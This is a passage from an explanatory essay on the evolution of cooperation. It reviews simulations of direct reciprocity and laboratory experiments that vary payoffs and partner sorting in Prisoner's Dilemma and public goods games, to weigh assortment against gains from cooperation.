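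In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), Matthijs van Veelen, Julián García and colleagues showed that the problem extends well beyond tit-for-tat. They simulated a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutation could produce any strategy that a machine with a finite number of internal states can carry out. The populations swung between cooperation and defection and spent more time defecting. With repetition alone, the rate of cooperation rarely rose above one half, even under the most favourable conditions. They attribute this to indirect invasions, in which a harmless mutant spreads by chance and allows another mutant to invade that could not have done so before. Every strategy has such harmless mutants. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* connects this theory with computer simulations.

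Indirect invasions also end periods of defection, so a population can return to cooperation without assortment. But van Veelen and his coauthors found that a small amount of assortment was enough to produce high levels of cooperation by conditional strategies. In the five-round game, assortment helps in two ways. At r = 0.15, a rare defector sometimes meets other defectors, so it can invade only once unconditional cooperators reach 63 per cent of the population, instead of 50. And if defectors do take over, tit-for-tat can return directly, because 0.15 is above the 0.12 threshold in the table. Without any reciprocators, unconditional cooperators would be safe from defectors only at an r above 0.4, which is the threshold given by Hamilton's rule.

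The mutation rate matters considerably, however. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) found that mutation increases cooperation when players interact repeatedly, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports almost complete cooperation over a broad range of mutation rates when populations are large and selection is strong. So reciprocity probably does not need assortment in every model. Its success without assortment depends on which mutants can arise and how often, and biologists rarely know either.

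### Leaving a partner who defects

Players' behaviour can create assortment, which these models usually treat as a fixed number. Suppose that cooperators and defectors pair up at random to play the donation game, and that a player leaves any partner who defects. Pairs of cooperators last ten rounds on average before chance separates them, while every other pair breaks up after one round. Players without a partner are then paired at random again. Cooperators soon spend most of their time with other cooperators, although nobody remembers old partners or can tell whether a new one will cooperate.

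| Cooperators in the population | Chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates | Chance that a defector's partner cooperates | Difference (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 9% | 1% | 0.08 |
| **50%** | 76% | 24% | 0.52 |
| **90%** | 93% | 59% | 0.35 |

With b = 10 and c = 4, cooperators earn more than defectors when r exceeds 0.4, which happens here when cooperators make up between 14 and 86 per cent of the population. Below 14 per cent, cooperators rarely meet one another and so have few cooperative partnerships to keep. Above 86 per cent, a defector who loses one cooperating partner nearly always finds another in the next round. A population that starts with more than 14 per cent cooperators therefore settles at about 86 per cent.

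In this example, the option to leave has much the same effect as tit-for-tat. It helps cooperation persist but does not help the first few cooperators. Whether the result counts as assortment or as an interaction benefit again depends on what a biologist measures.

In *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Wu, Fu and Wang (2011) simulated players on a square grid who tended to move to nearby empty places after defectors exploited them. Under strong selection, this kept cooperation stable over a wide range of conditions, and cooperation did best when many rounds passed between strategy updates. More rounds give cooperators time to get away before their losses affect which strategies spread. But strategies on a grid also spread to neighbouring places, so some of the assortment would have existed even if players had not moved.

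### Repetition and competition between groups

People often cooperate with strangers whom they don't expect to meet again. One explanation is that our ancestors dealt mostly with the same few people, so we treat a first meeting as the start of a relationship. Another is that groups with many cooperators displaced groups with few. Researchers tested both explanations in 2024, using simulations of human evolution and an experiment in Papua New Guinea.

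In the simulations, two players each started with an endowment of 1. The first could give any part of it to the second, who could then give any part of its own endowment to the first. Each gift doubled in value, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 2. The players ended with 2 each if both gave everything and 1 each if both gave nothing. There was no interaction benefit in a single exchange.

Players in this model could cooperate by degrees, unlike those in the donation game, and that made reciprocity much more fragile. A strategy consisted of an opening gift and a rule for answering the partner's latest gift. Some players escalated, giving more than they had received until both gave everything. Others de-escalated until both gave nothing. A third kind, called ambiguous, answered small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones, so giving settled somewhere in between.

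The simulated population had 40 groups of 24 players, who interacted only within their own group, usually for 100 exchanges. Cooperative reciprocity invaded and persisted under a wide range of conditions when the simulation excluded ambiguous strategies, but when they were allowed, it often invaded and never lasted.

The collapse began with drift, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Once everybody opened with large gifts, how strongly a player escalated hardly mattered, and populations drifted toward rules that were too generous. Suppose a mutant gives 0.8 and its partners answer with 0.98. It ends each exchange with 1 − 0.8 + 1.96 = 2.16, more than the 2 that the others earn. Had the partners answered with 0.82, the mutant would have ended with 1.84 and died out. Ambiguous players spread through the overly generous populations, and de-escalating players then replaced the ambiguous ones.

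Neither larger gains nor more relatedness prevented this. Cooperation stayed very low when gifts quadrupled in value instead of doubling, and it was hardly higher with 1,000 exchanges than with 100. Cutting migration almost to zero, which makes group members more closely related, raised cooperation only slightly. Without a further process, varying b/c and r in this model has only weak effects, and the differences are too small to support a reliable ranking of the two.

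Competition between groups did not do much better alone. In these simulations players met each partner once, neighbouring groups sometimes competed, and the winners replaced the losers. Cooperation within groups evolved only when three conditions held together:

- Few members moved between groups (8 of the 24 in each generation instead of 16).
- The richer group almost always won.
- Members moved before they played, so that the gains stayed in the group that had produced them.

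If members moved after playing, they took their gains with them, and a cooperative group had little advantage left when groups competed. Cooperative groups also sometimes competed against their own offshoots, which were just as cooperative.

Combining repetition with group competition often produced far more cooperation than the sum of what each produced alone, an effect the researchers call super-additive. It happened even in populations that started with only selfish players, with high migration, and with groups that never changed neighbours. Repetition made cooperative reciprocity possible but easy to lose. Groups that lost it became poorer and tended to lose their competitions, so competition mostly had to preserve reciprocity that already existed. The combination succeeded over a much wider range of conditions than either process alone, though not in every case. When the researchers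 let players make mistakes, repetition alone still failed, and the combination succeeded over an even wider range.

Small differences between groups were enough, making up only about 4 to 7 per cent of the total variation in strategies. That share is roughly the relatedness within groups (r), so r was probably around 0.05. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, Hamilton's rule would require r to be above 0.5. As in the work of van Veelen and his coauthors, a little assortment had a large effect because repetition had already brought cooperation close to being favoured.

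The researchers ran the experiment in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, where state institutions have little influence on daily life. The participants were adults from two horticultural groups, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who lived about 30 kilometres apart and remembered no hostilities between them. Each player received five kina, roughly half of a good day's wage, and played the same game of doubled gifts once and anonymously. Players knew only whether their partner belonged to their own group or the other. The second player decided in advance how to respond to each possible gift from zero to five kina.

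First players had about six times the odds of making a larger gift when their partner was from their own group, and second players had nearly five times the odds of returning a larger amount. Second players in both settings returned more when they had received more, but they tended to escalate within their own group and de-escalate with the other group. Of the three sets of simulations, only those that combined repetition with group competition reliably predicted this pattern.

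The prediction is fairly demanding because it covers the shape of people's responses as well as their favouritism toward their own group. But the result is still weak evidence about how the pattern arose. Only about 70 people played in each role, all from two neighbouring parts of one region. An upbringing that taught them to trust their own group might also have produced the same answers without any evolved psychology. The experiment kept the gains constant, so it cannot show whether larger gifts would have mattered more than shared membership.

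### Cooperation that depends on the opponent

*Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morozov and Feigel, 2026) reports high levels of cooperation without added assumptions about relatedness, population structure or explicit reciprocal arrangements. The result requires only that an individual's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent, for instance with its appearance or behaviour, and that individuals recognise opponents consistently over multiple encounters.

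In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?*, Morozov described a standard Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earn 10 each and a defector earns 20 from a cooperator, who loses 10. This is a donation game with b = 20 and c = 10, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 2 and there is no interaction benefit. If each individual has the same probability of cooperating with everybody, he said, a simulated population collapses into defection within about 500 generations. Letting that probability depend on the opponent makes cooperation possible by changing who helps whom, without increasing the gains.

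Morozov explained that a player in the model recognises an opponent as a member of some group and may be kind to its own group and nasty to another. This is very close to assortment, because help goes from cooperators to cooperators even if partners meet entirely at random. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population, its members help only each other and everybody else defects, a member earns 10 in one meeting out of ten and nothing in the rest, an average of 1, while the others earn nothing. The group can grow from a handful of members because it wastes no help on defectors.

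The members of a successful group also resemble each other because they descend from the same few ancestors. In Morozov's account, a popular individual's group multiplies rapidly until its members are "all the same", and what happens next depends on whether they like one another. Kay and colleagues would count such individuals as relatives. As Morozov claims in the abstract, the model makes no separate assumption about relatedness, but reproduction still makes the group's members related.

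Recognition-based cooperation is also closer to reciprocity than it first appears. In Neuroscience News' *Cooperation Emerges Naturally Through Recognition*, Morozov said that individuals only have to "remember who you interacted with and react in the same way". He also told Nautilus that willingness to cooperate can depend on a history of interactions as well as on appearance. A player that judges opponents by how they have behaved is at least partly responding to past help, though one that always treats a certain group kindly, whatever its members do, is not reciprocating.

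Cheats who look like cooperators are the obvious danger, unless others come to recognise the cheats as different. The same danger applies to the tags of Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod. Morozov left deception, such as hiding or blurring recognisable features, for future research.

Accounts of how long cooperation lasts differ somewhat. AlphaGalileo's press release *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* calls cooperative communities remarkably resilient to new defectors, but one of the two populations it follows over 2,000 generations collapses into selfishness. In the interview, Morozov described long plateaus in which one group dominates until a new mutant outcompetes it and a chaotic transition follows. This cycle could keep average cooperation high even though no cooperative group is permanent. Van Veelen and his coauthors similarly found that no reciprocal strategy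 is permanent.

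## Experiments that vary the gains from cooperation

In theory, larger gains can sustain cooperation between random partners who meet repeatedly and respond to each other, but not between partners who meet only once. Economists test this by paying strangers to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and changing either the payoffs or the chance of another round.

In the usual design, two players sit at separate computers, choose at the same time and then see the result. After each round, a random draw decides whether they play another. The probability that they do, δ (delta), is fixed and known to both players. At δ = 0.75, a pair plays four rounds on average. When the game ends, each player starts a new one with a new partner, often dozens of times in one session. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, most of which used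 this design. The data cover 2,415 participants, who made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ.

### Payoffs and strategic risk

To compare experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale every payoff table so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0. The game is then fully described by the gain g, which is how much more a player earns by defecting on a cooperator, and the loss ℓ, which is how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector. In the donation game with b = 10 and c = 4, mutual cooperation earns 6 and the gain and loss are both 4 before rescaling. Dividing by 6 gives g = ℓ = 0.67.

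The values of g and ℓ are equal in any donation game, but they differ when there is an interaction benefit (d). With d = 2, mutual cooperation is worth 8, so g falls to 0.25 and ℓ only to 0.5. Comparing g and ℓ therefore distinguishes experiments that varied the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) from those that varied the interaction benefit.

Suppose a player is certain that the partner follows the Grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Cooperating is worthwhile for a selfish player if

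δ ≥ g / (1 + g)

In the donation game this becomes δb ≥ c, which is Hamilton's rule with the chance of another round in place of relatedness. In the running example, δ has to be at least 0.4.

Strangers are rarely so certain of each other. If the partner is equally likely to follow Grim or always defect, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (g + ℓ) / (1 + g + ℓ)

The loss ℓ now matters because the partner may defect, and the threshold in the example rises to 0.57. Economists call cooperation "risk dominant" when δ meets this condition.

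Strategic risk can also be expressed as how confident a player must be that the partner follows Grim for cooperating to be worthwhile. In the example, this confidence must exceed 22 per cent at δ = 0.75 and 67 per cent at δ = 0.5. The second figure is also the share of the population that tit-for-tat needs when pairs meet for two rounds. The calculation is the same, except that a player's belief replaces the true share of cooperators.

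### Larger gains in repeated games

Dreber and colleagues' 2008 experiment, which is in the pooled data, cleanly tests the effect of the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c). Both of its games were donation games with δ at 0.75. Raising b/c from 1.5 to 2 lowered the estimated share of players who always defected from 64 to 30 per cent.

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the interaction benefit in an experiment with three sets of payoffs that differed only in the reward for mutual cooperation. On a scale where b is 25 and c is 13, the interaction benefit was −5, 3 or 11. At −5, two cooperators earned less than two separate gifts would have given them. The last column of the table is a statistical estimate based on the players' choices.

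| Interaction benefit (d) | Average number of rounds | Confidence needed to cooperate | Players who always defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−5** | 2 | Never worthwhile | 91% |
| **3** | 2 | 72% | 76% |
| **11** | 2 | 38% | 49% |
| **−5** | 4 | 81% | 66% |
| **3** | 4 | 27% | 11% |
| **11** | 4 | 16% | 0% |

This is good evidence for Jaffe's view that gains can drive cooperation. The players were strangers who met at random, the cost and benefit of a single gift stayed the same, and a single round was always a Prisoner's Dilemma because d never reached 13. Yet in the four-round games, the share of constant defectors went from two thirds to none when the interaction benefit changed.

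Larger gains from cooperation had a stronger effect when the game lasted more rounds. Doubling the average number of rounds cut the share of constant defectors by 65 percentage points when d was 3, but by only 25 points when d was −5.

Many players did not cooperate even when cooperation was worthwhile in principle. Three of the pooled treatments had δ at 0.875, and cooperation was risk dominant in all of them. In one, b/c was 4, so a player needed only 5 per cent confidence in the partner, and 86 per cent of players opened their seventh game by cooperating. In the other two, players needed 29 and 35 per cent confidence, and only about a third cooperated. One of these two had an unusual payoff table. A gift cost more than it was worth to the partner, and mutual cooperation was profitable only because the interaction benefit, d, was large. A large d does not make cooperation safe if cooperating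 with a defector is very costly.

In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, players cooperated significantly more in games with a random ending than in control games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. The possibility of a future reward or punishment therefore mattered in addition to the number of rounds. A later comparison by Lugovskyy and colleagues, in which groups contributed to a common fund, found no such difference in average contributions.

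### How players learn to cooperate or defect

Early experiments found much weaker effects of repetition. When Roth and Murnighan raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895 in 1978, first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. Their participants played one repeated game per treatment, against a programmed opponent. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the newer data to estimate what would have happened with more practice.

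| Repeated games played | Cooperation at δ = 0.105 | Cooperation at δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 49% | 62% |
| **Seventh** | 30% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth** | 20% | 81% |

Experience increased the effect of δ from 13 to 61 percentage points. Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when no equilibrium could support it, that is, when a selfish player would gain by defecting even on a partner who followed Grim.

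Players learned partly from previous partners. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so, even though they were probably now facing someone else. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of fifteen rounds than after one of five. If players start close to the confidence they need to cooperate, a few lucky or unlucky meetings could therefore send a whole session toward cooperation or defection.

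This resembles the thresholds in Queller's rule, where cooperators do better once they are common enough. But the change in these experiments comes from people revising their choices over an hour or two, whereas in evolution it comes from successful types leaving more descendants. Cooperators were also common from the start, with 54 per cent of players cooperating in the first game where cooperation was risk dominant and 36 per cent where it was not. These experiments are therefore much better evidence about how cooperation is maintained than about how it spreads when rare, which is where the theory gives assortment its largest role.

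### Payoffs in a single meeting

If players cared only about their own money, changing the payoffs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would not affect their choices, because defecting always earns more. In practice, many people cooperate, and researchers disagree about which payoffs influence them.

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) analysed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. "Risk" is the loss from cooperating with a defector and "temptation" is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, each measured relative to another payoff. Mengel found that risk best explained differences between games played once, while temptation best explained differences between games with a fixed number of rounds. She concluded that policies to make cooperation less risky, such as information campaigns or direct transfers, were more promising than policies to reduce temptation.

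An interaction benefit reduces only temptation, while a lower cost reduces both risk and temptation. If risk mattered more than temptation, an interaction benefit would increase cooperation less than a lower cost would.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on the finding about risk in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, which reanalysed Mengel's 73 single-meeting games. Some of these games were not strict Prisoner's Dilemmas, and in others two players could earn more in total if one exploited the other than if both cooperated. In the 36 games without these features, the estimated effect of risk shrank by more than four fifths and was no longer statistically significant. With so few games, a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

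Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments, varying risk, temptation and efficiency independently. Efficiency is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, as a share of the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the first experiment, students and online workers each played eight games without learning the results between games. Risk had no significant effect, while greater temptation reduced cooperation and greater efficiency increased it. In the second, about 1,600 online workers each played a single game, and only efficiency still affected cooperation. The effect of temptation may have disappeared because people notice it mainly when they can compare several games.

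Efficiency had a fairly small effect on cooperation. Tripling the gain from mutual cooperation, from 100 to 300 units, raised average cooperation in the second experiment from 52 to 59 per cent. About 15 per cent of the effect came from players expecting more cooperation from their partners.

It is tempting to read this as evidence for an interaction benefit, since efficiency concerns what two cooperators earn together. But the experimenters raised efficiency by lowering the payoff for mutual defection, and they lowered the payoff for cooperating with a defector in proportion. In one pair of games this had the following effect:

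| | Low efficiency | High efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit (b)** | 200 | 400 |
| **Cost (c)** | 220 | 110 |
| **Benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c)** | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| **Interaction benefit (d)** | 120 | 10 |
| **Cooperation in the second experiment** | 47% | 61% |

The interaction benefit, d, fell in all four such pairs while the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, rose, so a larger d cannot have attracted people to the more efficient games. They may have responded to the higher b/c or to the larger total gain, but the design does not separate these two explanations.

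### Estimates from six decades of experiments

The Cooperation Databank contains six decades of experiments published in English, Chinese and Japanese. *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) uses these data to analyse 2,340 cooperation rates from Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, with 229,528 participants in total. It measures payoffs with the K index, the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. In the running example, K is 6/14, or 0.43. The index is closely related to strategic risk, because cooperation in a repeated game is risk dominant when δ is at least 1 − K.

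The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* gives estimates of how payoffs, sanctions and communication affect cooperation. Sanctions let players or experimenters reward cooperation or punish defection, and communication lets players talk before they choose. The table converts the estimates into percentages, starting from a game in which half the players cooperate. In a donation game, the change in K corresponds to raising b/c from 1.5 to 4.

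| Change | Estimated cooperation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| **K index raised from 0.2 to 0.6** | 58% | 1.8% |
| **Sanctions added** | 61% | 3.4% |
| **Communication added** | 63% | 3.6% |

Payoffs appear to matter less than sanctions and communication, but the effect in the first row depends on how much the payoffs changed, and sanctions also change payoffs. Communication does not change the payoffs, but in a model that included all the features, the effect of K was about four fifths smaller when players could communicate, perhaps because promises gave them another reason to trust each other.

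Explained variance is also a poor guide to causal importance here. The studies differed in many ways, including their instructions and participants, and all the features in the main model together explained only about 13 per cent of the variation. Jin and colleagues also examined experiments that changed one feature within the same study, which is a better test of cause and effect. In these experiments too, people cooperated more when individual and collective interests conflicted less.

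They found inconsistent evidence on whether playing repeatedly with the same partner increases cooperation. This does not necessarily contradict the experiments with random endings. In most of the studies that recorded whether players knew the number of rounds, they did know, so an average over these studies is weak evidence about games in which another round is always possible. Keeping the same partner also differs from assortment, because defectors keep their partners just as cooperators do.

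### Returns and thresholds in public goods games

In a linear public goods game, each player divides some money between a private account and a common fund. Every unit in the fund pays each member the same return, whoever contributed it. With four players and a return of 0.4, a player who contributes one unit gets 0.4 back, for a net cost of 0.6, and the other three gain 1.2 in total. A return of 0.75 lowers the cost to 0.25 and raises the others' gain to 2.25. The benefit-to-cost ratio rises from 2 to 9, but each player still earns more by keeping the money. The game has no interaction benefit, because every contribution adds the same amount.

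Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 studies found that the return significantly affected contributions. Jin and colleagues later found the same across 1,110 contribution rates in the Databank. They estimated that raising the return from 0.4 to 0.75 would increase contributions from 50 to about 56 per cent, a small effect for such a large rise in b/c.

Public goods games with a threshold come closer to testing an interaction benefit, because contributions produce nothing until they reach a fixed total. Contributions were higher in threshold games than in games where every contribution counts, a difference equivalent to a rise from 50 to 57 per cent.

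This is weaker evidence for synergy than it looks, because these games combine increasing returns with decreasing ones. As in Archetti and Scheuring's model, a contribution makes a difference only when the others have almost reached the threshold. The evidence also comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in the total gain available as well as in whether they had a threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette's three payoff tables are a better test because they differ only in the reward for mutual cooperation.

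### Grouping players by their motives

The experiments described so far measured payoffs in money, but a person may also value mutual cooperation for its own sake. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded in the published version of their survey that altruism and trust did not seem to matter much in indefinitely repeated games. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, suspected that earlier studies had missed an effect of such preferences because cooperative people behave differently depending on who they play with.

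They recruited 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn. Each player earned 15 euros if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 25 and the cooperator nothing. This is a donation game with a b/c of 1.5. Participants first said what they would do in a single game if their partner cooperated. The 44 per cent who said they would cooperate too, earning 10 euros less than if they defected, counted as prosocial and the rest as selfish.

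For someone who prefers mutual cooperation to the extra 10 euros, the game is a stag hunt. Their preferences in effect add an interaction benefit larger than the cost, although the payoff table includes none.

Participants then played twenty repeated games within a group that was entirely prosocial, entirely selfish or mixed. In the main experiment, Kölle and colleagues told participants what kind of group they were in and set δ at 0.6, too low to make cooperation worthwhile for purely selfish players. Another version omitted this announcement, and a third raised δ to 0.8, high enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation. The table shows cooperation in the first round of each game, with the average of the two separated groups in the last column.

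| Version | Prosocial groups | Selfish groups | Mixed groups | Average of prosocial and selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.6, announced** | 72% | 18% | 35% | 45% |
| **δ = 0.6, not announced** | 68% | 22% | 46% | 45% |
| **δ = 0.8, announced** | 85% | 40% | 67% | 63% |

With identical monetary payoffs, prosocial groups cooperated four times as much as selfish ones. The difference persisted without the announcement, so being told that the other players were cooperative cannot fully explain it. Intelligence is also an unlikely explanation, because the two types did equally well on a reasoning test. However, prosocial participants were more willing to follow an arbitrary rule that cost them money.

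The results are strong evidence against the view that only monetary payoffs matter, but they do not show that grouping similar people together creates much cooperation. The prosocial and selfish groups contained different people, so the gap between them combines the effect of a player's own type with the effect of the other players' types. The last two columns give a rough idea of the effect of grouping. Separating the types raised average cooperation from 35 to 45 per cent in the main experiment, but made almost no difference without the announcement and slightly lowered it at δ = 0.8. The 10-point gain may be partly due to chance, since cooperation in mixed groups did not differ significantly between the first two versions.

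Few experiments change both the value of cooperating and who meets whom, so this comparison is useful for assessing Jaffe's ranking. Moving from mixed to fully separated groups, the largest possible increase in assortment by type, raised average cooperation by at most 10 points. Increasing δ from 0.6 to 0.8, which doubles the average length of a relationship from 2.5 to 5 rounds, raised cooperation in mixed groups by 32 points. In this laboratory, the value of future cooperation mattered more than assortment. Separation could have a much larger effect in evolution, because prosocial groups earn more and would leave more descendants. The experimenters kept every group's membership fixed, so prosocial groups could not grow this way.

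## Experiments that vary who meets whom

Kölle and colleagues sorted students, which raised average cooperation by at most ten points. Other economists have usually found larger effects when they sorted people by how much they contributed to a common fund or let them pick their own partners. Most of these experiments hold the payoffs constant, so they measure how assortment affects cooperation at a given benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c).

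### Groups formed from past contributions

In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, Gächter and Thöni (2005) had students in St. Gallen play a public goods game once, in random groups of three. Each student had 20 units, and every unit in the common fund paid each member 0.6, which gives a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 3.

The experimenters then ranked the students by contribution. The top three formed one group, the next three another, and so on. The experimenters told the students about the sorting, showed them what their new group members had contributed, and let them play ten rounds together. The students had not known about the sorting when they made their first contributions, so they had no reason to pose as cooperators. Students in the control groups played the same ten rounds with randomly assigned group members.

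The table shows average contributions out of 20. The bottom row follows approximately from the other figures.

| Groups | Sorted | Random |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| **Most cooperative third** | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| **Middle third** | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| **Least cooperative third** | About 8 | About 5 |

Sorting raised contributions from 48 to 70 per cent of what the students had. The first row is the fairest comparison, because Gächter and Thöni ranked the random groups only afterwards, by their contributions over all ten rounds. This makes the top random groups look as good as possible and the bottom ones as bad as possible, so the last row may overstate the advantage of sorting.

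Surprisingly, the least cooperative students, who had contributed 0.8 units on average in the first game, gave about ten times as much when grouped with one another. Gächter and Thöni suggest that these students realised they had nobody to exploit and had to cooperate to earn anything. Their cooperation had collapsed by the last round, whereas the median student in the groups of the most cooperative students still gave all 20 units.

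The same experiment also let members of some groups punish each other by paying 1 unit to take 3 from another member. This raised contributions in random groups from 9.5 to 16.4, a larger increase than sorting produced without punishment. Punishment does not raise b/c, so this result does not show that payoffs matter more than assortment. Punishment also destroys some of the earnings. The top sorted groups contributed as much without punishment as the best random groups did with it, so they ended up with higher earnings.

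An earlier attempt at sorting, by Ockenfels and Weimann in 1999, had no effect. They grouped people by their contributions over ten rounds of a repeated game. Selfish players often contribute early in such a game to keep others contributing, so the "cooperative" groups probably contained many of them.

### Sorting that nobody knows about

The students in St. Gallen knew that they were among similar people, and this knowledge alone might have encouraged the cooperators. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007), in *Disposition, History and Contributions in Public Goods Experiments*, kept the sorting secret. Twelve people played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, after everyone had chosen a contribution, the four highest contributors formed one group, the next four a second and the lowest four a third. In the control condition, the groups were random in every round.

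The experiment by Gunnthorsdottir and her coauthors is one of the few that vary both assortment and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c). The fund paid each member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 for every unit contributed, which gives ratios of about 1.3, 3 and 9. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) report in their survey, *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, that total contributions were higher with sorting at all three rates of return, and that they declined more slowly. By the fourth round at the latest, people who had given more than 30 per cent in the first round contributed more under sorting than similar people in the control condition. Gunnthorsdottir's team attributes this difference to high contributors meeting fewer free-riders under sorting.

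The effect of sorting thus did not depend on one particular choice of payoffs, but Guido and colleagues describe it as not large. The experimenters only switched sorting on or off, as Montoreano and Jaffe did with tags, so there are no values of relatedness (r) to compare with those of b/c, and the two cannot be ranked.

Experiments disagree about whether telling people how they were sorted affects cooperation beyond the effect of the sorting itself. De Oliveira and colleagues formed groups of three from people they had classified as selfish or as conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute if others do. Telling people about their group's composition raised contributions only in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators. A 2017 experiment, *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*, found that knowing about the sorting had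 no effect.

### The incentive to behave well

When people know that their contributions will determine whom they are grouped with later, sorting gives them a selfish reason to contribute. In an example with twelve players, each has 10 units, and a fund pays every member of a four-person group 0.5 for each unit contributed. If groups are random, a player who withholds all 10 units saves 10 and loses 5 in payments from the fund, so withholding is always profitable.

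Now suppose that the four highest contributors form a group, then the next four, and so on, with ties broken at random. If ten players give everything and two give nothing, eight contributors land in fully cooperative groups and earn 20 each. The other two share a group with the free-riders and earn 10 each, so a contributor can expect 18 on average. A contributor who instead gave nothing would be grouped with the two free-riders and one remaining contributor, and would earn only 15. The free-riders already earn 20 and also have no reason to change. Ten of the twelve therefore contribute fully, even if they are all selfish.

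In *Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping* (2010), Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues told participants that they would be grouped by how much they contributed. Contributions settled close to the predicted level, at which all but two or three of the twelve participants give everything, and stayed there for 80 rounds.

Such experiments change two things at once. Cooperators meet more cooperators, which is assortment, and defectors later lose good partners, which changes the payoffs of the whole relationship. The second effect resembles tit-for-tat, except that defectors are penalized by losing partners instead of by a partner's retaliation. A rise in contributions under open sorting is therefore evidence for the two effects together. Gächter and Thöni's surprise sorting comes closer to isolating assortment, but the behavior of their least cooperative students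 showed that some strategic motives remained.

### Choosing partners

In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) let participants influence who they were grouped with. Sixteen participants played 20 rounds in groups of four, with a b/c of 2. Every three rounds, they saw each other participant's average contribution and could pay a small fee to rank the others as future group members. A computer grouped the four people who ranked one another most highly, then the next four, until everyone had a group. In the control condition, the groups never changed.

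Participants who could choose contributed 7.0 units out of 10 on average, against 3.8 in the fixed groups. Punishment without choice raised contributions about as much, to 7.1. But participants who could choose earned 88 per cent of the maximum, compared with 81 per cent for those who could punish and 77 per cent in the control groups.

The last round helps to distinguish real cooperators from imitators, because nobody then has a future partner to impress. Kamei and Putterman (2013) report in *Play it Again* that half the members of the most cooperative groups still gave everything in that round, while almost 88 per cent of people in the control groups gave nothing. Average contributions fell by about 30 per cent in the last round, so some of the earlier giving had been meant to impress future partners. The test is only approximate, because a real conditional cooperator who expects others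 to stop giving will stop too.

Letting people choose their groups sustains cooperation only if the groups can refuse them. When Ehrhart and Keser let anybody join any group, free-riders kept moving into the cooperative groups and the cooperators kept leaving to found new ones. Ahn and colleagues later found the highest contributions when a group's members had to approve each newcomer, but these groups stayed small. In the first version of their experiment, where a larger group would have created more total benefit, average earnings were therefore lower than under free movement. Assortment and synergy can thus conflict, because excluding free-riders may mean giving up the advantages of size.

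Being able to refuse a partner may not be enough to raise cooperation, however. Kamei and Putterman describe an experiment by Riedl and Ule in which participants played 60 Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners and saw only each partner's previous move. Cooperation averaged about 10 per cent whether or not participants could decline to play, but rose to more than 50 per cent when each could choose between two possible partners. Competition for partners seems to have mattered more than the freedom to decline, perhaps because declining only avoided a loss, while players with a good reputation could now be chosen for games that a rival would otherwise have played.

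Whether participants or the experimenter form the groups seems to make little difference. Across 12 papers on public goods games, Guido and colleagues found average contributions of 56 per cent when people formed their own groups and 60 per cent when the experimenter did, a difference that was not significant. Cooperators were about equally likely to end up in mostly cooperative groups in both cases.

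### Varying the gains and the choice of partners together

Kamei and Putterman varied both the gains from cooperation and the information people had when choosing partners. People in groups of ten played a public goods game in pairs, ranking possible partners before each round. In some sessions, full cooperation earned a pair 30 per cent more than no cooperation (b/c = 1.9), and in others 70 per cent more (b/c = 5.7). People saw all, about half or none of what a possible partner had done with others. The table gives average contributions out of 10.

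| Information about past contributions | b/c of 1.9 | b/c of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| **About half** | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| **All** | 3.9 | 7.4 |

Tripling b/c added between 2.9 and 3.5 points, depending on the level of information. Going from no information to full information added 2.2 points at the lower b/c and 2.8 at the higher one. Tripling b/c therefore had a somewhat larger effect than providing full information, and each change had a slightly larger effect when combined with the other.

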